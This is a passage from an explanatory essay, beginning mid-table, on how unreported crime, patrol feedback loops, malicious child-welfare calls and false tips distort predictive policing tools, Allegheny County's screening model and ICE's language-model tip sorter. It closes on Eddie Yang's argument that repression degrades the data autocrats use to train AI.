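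| As text to sort | Tips to US immigration officers | How soon someone reads the tip, and under which heading |

A model trained on reports as labels can't distinguish a change in reporting from a change in crime. A model that takes reports as inputs can misjudge a family whose former landlord keeps calling, even if it correctly estimates what an extra call usually means. A language model that sorts tips can work as intended and still put a convincing lie at the front of the queue, because its task is to identify what a tip alleges, not to determine whether it is true.

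### Crimes that nobody reports

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where more will happen, so that police can patrol there. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) studied what happens when victims in some districts report crimes less often than victims in others. It used a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, which asked whether they had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% had been victims, and 13% to 33% of those victims had reported the crime.

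Usaquén, one of the wealthiest districts, had the highest share of victims of crime and the lowest rate of reporting. Out of every 1,000 residents, 180 were victims and about 23 reported it. In Kennedy, a working- and lower-class district, 130 were victims and about 36 reported it. Based on reports alone, Kennedy would appear to have more crime per resident, although a larger share of Usaquén's residents were victims.

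Akpinar and her colleagues simulated six years of crime at these rates, then removed the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Like the software from PredPol, one of the largest American suppliers, both models temporarily raised the forecast for the area around each crime. Every day, each model chose 50 kilometre-wide squares for the police to patrol, about 6% of the city.

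The model trained on all crimes selected about the right number of squares in each district. The model trained on reports selected 20% of the right number in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported crimes, a square needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy for this model to select it.

The distortion in this simulation came from victims who didn't report crimes. It included no false reports, but malicious ones could produce the same pattern. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 burglaries, and victims report 28% of them in the first district and 13% in the second. The police will have 280 records from the first and 130 from the second. They would have the same totals if victims in both districts reported 13% and people in the first also reported 150 burglaries that never happened.

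In the simulation, dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of squares in each district closer to the truth, but the model still often selected the wrong squares. If the police know about 13 burglaries out of 100, dividing by 0.13 restores the total but still places all the crime around those 13 addresses. A full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, which would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas.

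The errors in Bogotá did not consistently favour rich or poor districts. The American research that Akpinar and colleagues review is also mixed. Xie and Lauritsen found that victims were most likely to report an assault when both victim and attacker were black. But Desmond and colleagues found that residents of black neighbourhoods in Milwaukee became far less likely to report crimes after news spread of police violence against an unarmed black man. A model trained on those reports could forecast less crime in these neighbourhoods even if crime had not fallen.

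### How patrols produce their own evidence

Police also record crimes they discover themselves, mostly in the places they patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined drug crime in Oakland, California, because a national health survey let them estimate drug use without police records. They estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city. But two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of Oakland.

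Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. They then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The forecasts concentrated increasingly on the places that police were already visiting. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how the feedback loop could work but not how strong it is in practice.

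*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A and each black ball for one in area B. Every day, an officer draws a ball at random, goes to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

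Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. The share of black balls approaches 100%, so the officer ends up going almost only to B, although patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52% of the visits. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the shares settle at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the police never learn that the rates are equal.

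A simpler example, without the random draws, shows why the rule for sending patrols matters. Two areas have the same amount of crime, but hostile neighbours in A have made extra complaints, so the police start with 60 records from A and 40 from B. They have ten patrols, and each patrol records ten crimes a month wherever it goes.

| How the police divide patrols | Residents' reports per month | A's share of all records after a year |
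|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | None | 60% |
| All to the area with more records | None | 97% |
| In proportion to past records | 50 from A, 50 from B | 52% |
| In proportion to past records | 60 from A, 40 from B | 60% |

In the first row, six patrols go to A and record 60 crimes in the first month, while four go to B and record 40. This brings the totals to 120 and 80, and after a year they are 780 and 520. A's share is still 60%, but the police have 13 times as many records as at the start, and these seem to confirm the original mistake. In the second row, A has 160 of the 200 records after one month and 1,260 of the 1,300 after a year.

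### Do victims' reports break the loop?

PredPol (2019) told its critics that its data came directly from victims and covered only each incident's type, place, time and case number. The company has also said it doesn't use arrests or drug crimes. This is a good objection to applying the Oakland results directly to its product, because victims can report a burglary whether or not police are nearby. In the table, 50 honest reports a month from each area reduce A's share from 60% to 52%.

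Ensign and colleagues' formula gives a similar result for the areas with 10% and 11% rates. If residents' reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the crimes police discover, B gets about 54% of the visits instead of nearly all of them. The remaining error is larger when areas differ more. In one pair of Oakland neighbourhoods, the formula gives the busier one about 66% of the patrols, when it should have received 61%. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's algorithm, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many residents' reports.

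One proposed correction is for the developer to ignore some of the crimes that police discover in the places they visit most. If officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the developer ignores 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. When the two places have equal crime rates and officers discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, nine from each remain in the data. In simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the true rates.

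The correction accounts only for where the police went, and it assumes that residents' reports are accurate. In the last row of the table, residents' reports would keep A's share at 60% even without any patrols. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum similarly says that communities report crime at different rates, so replacing arrests with citizens' reports doesn't make the data representative. Lum adds that the Oakland records included incidents that never led to an arrest.

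The strength of the loop in real cities depends on how much crime the patrols discover. In a Pittsburgh trial cited by Akpinar and colleagues, officers made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots, too few to distort a forecast much. Serious violent crime fell by 34% in the temporary hot spots. If patrols deter crime this well, recorded crime may fall where police patrol, and the software may then send them elsewhere even though the patrols are working. But a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistically significant fall in crime.

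The Markup, a news organisation, examined predictions that PredPol had delivered to police. It found that the neighbourhoods the software targeted differed persistently in race and income from those it didn't. This is better evidence of who was affected than a simulation, but the differences alone can't show how much of the targeting came from biased records and how much from real differences in crime.

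Going back to older methods wouldn't necessarily help. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Hot spots policing, a simpler practice of sending officers to areas with many past crimes, also created feedback. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some simulations, the feedback led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. A city would need to test its own records to learn which areas its software is likely to over-police.

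### Calls that raise a family's score

In Allegheny County, the number of earlier calls about a child is one of many inputs to the child welfare screening tool's score. The county now trains the tool to predict whether a judge will remove a child from home, so a malicious caller can't create a false training label simply by calling again, but can still change the inputs.

Suppose judges remove 2% of children with one call about them in the past year and 10% of those with three. A man who makes two false calls about his former wife could move her child from the first group to the second. A model that used only the number of calls would then raise its estimate of the child's risk of removal from 2% to 10%, although nothing in the home had changed. The real tool has many other inputs, so two calls would probably have a smaller effect.

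Retraining the model might help such families but would make it less useful for others. Suppose sincere callers report 100 children three times each, and judges remove ten of the children from their homes. Malicious callers then report another 100 children three times each, and judges remove two. The retrained model would give all 200 children a risk of 6%, which is too low for the first group, where the rate is 10%, and too high for the second, where it is 2%.

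High-scoring children had a higher rate of hospital visits for injuries, which supports the tool as a whole. But that evaluation compared groups of children, so it can't show which families' scores rose because of malicious calls. Calls still influence which families investigators visit, and therefore which cases reach a judge.

Malicious calls are hard to count. Experts and family lawyers told WSHU (2025), a public radio station, that people across the United States commonly make anonymous accusations of child abuse to hurt someone. The station gives jealous former partners, angry landlords and rejected relatives as examples. According to ProPublica's *New York Bans Anonymous Child Welfare Reports*, agencies ultimately consider 83% of all allegations, anonymous or not, to be unfounded. This figure doesn't measure how many callers lied, because some will have made an honest mistake and others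 will have correctly reported abuse that investigators couldn't confirm.

### New York's ban on anonymous calls

New York's governor signed the Anti-Harassment in Reporting Act on 19 December 2025. Callers to the state's child-abuse hotline must now give their names, which the state keeps confidential, according to NYU Law's *Family Defense Clinic achieves legislative reform of child abuse reporting*. The clinic had campaigned for the law for four years. NYU Law describes New York as the second state to ban anonymous reports, after Texas, while Newsday describes it as the third.

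ProPublica reports that anonymous calls led to investigations involving more than 4,000 children a year in New York. Legal Aid Society's *Statement on the Legislature Transmitting the Anti Harassment in Reporting Act* (2025) gives a similar figure for New York City alone in 2023. State senator Jabari Brisport, who sponsored the act, argued that false reports were already illegal but the state had virtually no way to investigate them if the caller was anonymous.

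Callers have to identify themselves to the state but not to the family they accuse. This gives honest neighbours more protection from revenge than the Russian code of 1649, which brought accuser and accused face to face. But a parent may still guess who called, and some people may not trust the state to keep their names secret.

Critics say the law will also stop people from reporting real abuse. *Legislation passed by Governor Hochul makes it harder to save the lives*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, describes two severely underweight boys whom an investigator found after anonymous calls. Their mother had been feeding them only infant cereal and baby bottles. AEI argues that the state would have ignored those calls under the new law. That would be true if the callers had still refused to give their names, but some callers who prefer anonymity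 would presumably identify themselves if they had to.

Suppose 70 of 1,000 anonymous calls are true, and the new rule stops 60% of the false calls and 20% of the true ones. The hotline then receives 428 calls, 56 of them true. The share of true calls rises from 7% to 13%, and investigators have far fewer families to visit, but they lose 14 true reports. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the unnecessary investigations cause, and on whether investigators use the time they save to find other children in danger.

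A ban on anonymous calls would also affect any model that uses the number of calls as an input. If the law reduces calls, a model trained on earlier data could give families lower risk scores even though their risk hasn't fallen. Its developers would need to compare families with similar records from before and after the ban, and retrain the model if the same number of calls now indicated a different level of risk. New York's law doesn't apply to Allegheny County, which is in Pennsylvania.

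### A language model reads tips to ICE

Since 2 May 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a language model to process tips that people submit online. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* (2025), an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of its AI systems, says that the model writes a short summary of each tip and recommends a category from a fixed list. Analysts see the summary before they review the details, and the category helps them find urgent cases sooner. The technology company Palantir supplied the system.

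DHS says the system uses commercial language models that their providers trained on public data, without further training on the agency's data. A thousand false tips about one restaurant could waste analysts' time and lead officers to visit it, but they wouldn't change how the model processes tips about other restaurants.

The model could still mishandle an individual tip. Suppose a landlord writes that a tenant who owes three months' rent is smuggling people. A summary that mentions only the smuggling would be accurate, but it would leave out the landlord's possible motive. The risk may be greater for tips in languages other than English, because the model always writes its summary in English and an analyst must click a button to translate the full description. Someone who knows which accusations ICE considers urgent could also exaggerate a tip to get faster attention.

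DHS classifies the system as "not high-impact". According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the White House budget office defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. DHS put 35 of its law enforcement uses in that category in 2025. DHS initially presumed that another ICE system, which extracts addresses from records such as warrants, was high-impact but later decided it was not, according to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (2025).

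The classification of the tip system is reasonable if analysts read every tip and make their own decisions. It is harder to defend if they rely mainly on the summaries, or if they have so many tips that they never reach the less urgent ones. A true report of a serious crime could then go unread because the model put it in the wrong category.

As of late 2026, the inventory entry doesn't include the number of tips ICE receives, the share that turn out to be accurate, or how often analysts reject the model's category, so it offers no basis for estimating how often the system gives priority to a false accusation. Counting rejected categories would help, but an analyst can agree that a tip alleges smuggling without knowing whether any smuggling took place. To measure accuracy, ICE would need to thoroughly investigate a random sample of tips from every category, including tips that would normally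 wait.

### What a state can't learn from frightened people

People who fear punishment for their opinions change their behaviour to hide them, which leaves less useful information in the data an autocrat could use to train AI to identify opponents. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this an "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. In the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang predicts that AI will perform worse as repression increases.

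Suppose 1,000 of a town's 10,000 people oppose the government. Before a crackdown, 60% of the opponents and 2% of everyone else post criticism online. That makes 600 opponents and 180 other people, so 77% of those who post criticism are opponents. After the crackdown, only 2% of the opponents and 1% of everyone else post anything that looks like criticism, perhaps a careless joke. That makes 20 opponents and 90 others, so opponents are now only 18% of the people whose posts look critical.

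The state could ask people to denounce opponents who no longer speak openly. But many people would denounce others over private grudges, as they did in Nazi Germany, and fear of being denounced would make everyone else more guarded.

Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) credits Yang with testing specific hypotheses against quantitative data, whereas earlier essays relied on broad arguments. Research on facial recognition seems to point the other way. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) reports that a different Yang, the economist David Yang, and his colleagues found that authoritarian states such as China may have an advantage in this technology because they give private companies huge amounts of surveillance data.

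The two arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of data. People can hide a political opinion much more easily than they can hide their faces from every street camera. Cameras may identify everyone who attends a protest, but they can't show what people who stayed at home think of the government. Eddie Yang's argument is therefore stronger for systems that try to detect hidden dissent than for systems that track people the state already wants to find.

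A state may also be able to learn from people in other countries. Yang warns in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, which he co-wrote, that data from democracies can be valuable to repressive AI. A state could train a model on criticism that people abroad express freely, then use it to find similar statements at home. This would help a censor find posts that criticise the government indirectly, but it would be much less useful against people who post nothing.

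A good way to test Yang's argument would be to train the same kind of model on data from before and after a crackdown, then compare its predictions with independent evidence of people's opinions, such as an anonymous survey that respondents trust. Arrest records would be a poor substitute, because if the police arrest whomever the model flags, the records will make the model look accurate. Yang's argument would be weaker if the model remained just as accurate after the crackdown, or if foreign data, travel records or purchases restored any accuracy it had lost. The regime's survival would not be evidence against the argument, since a government can frighten people into obedience without knowing what they think.
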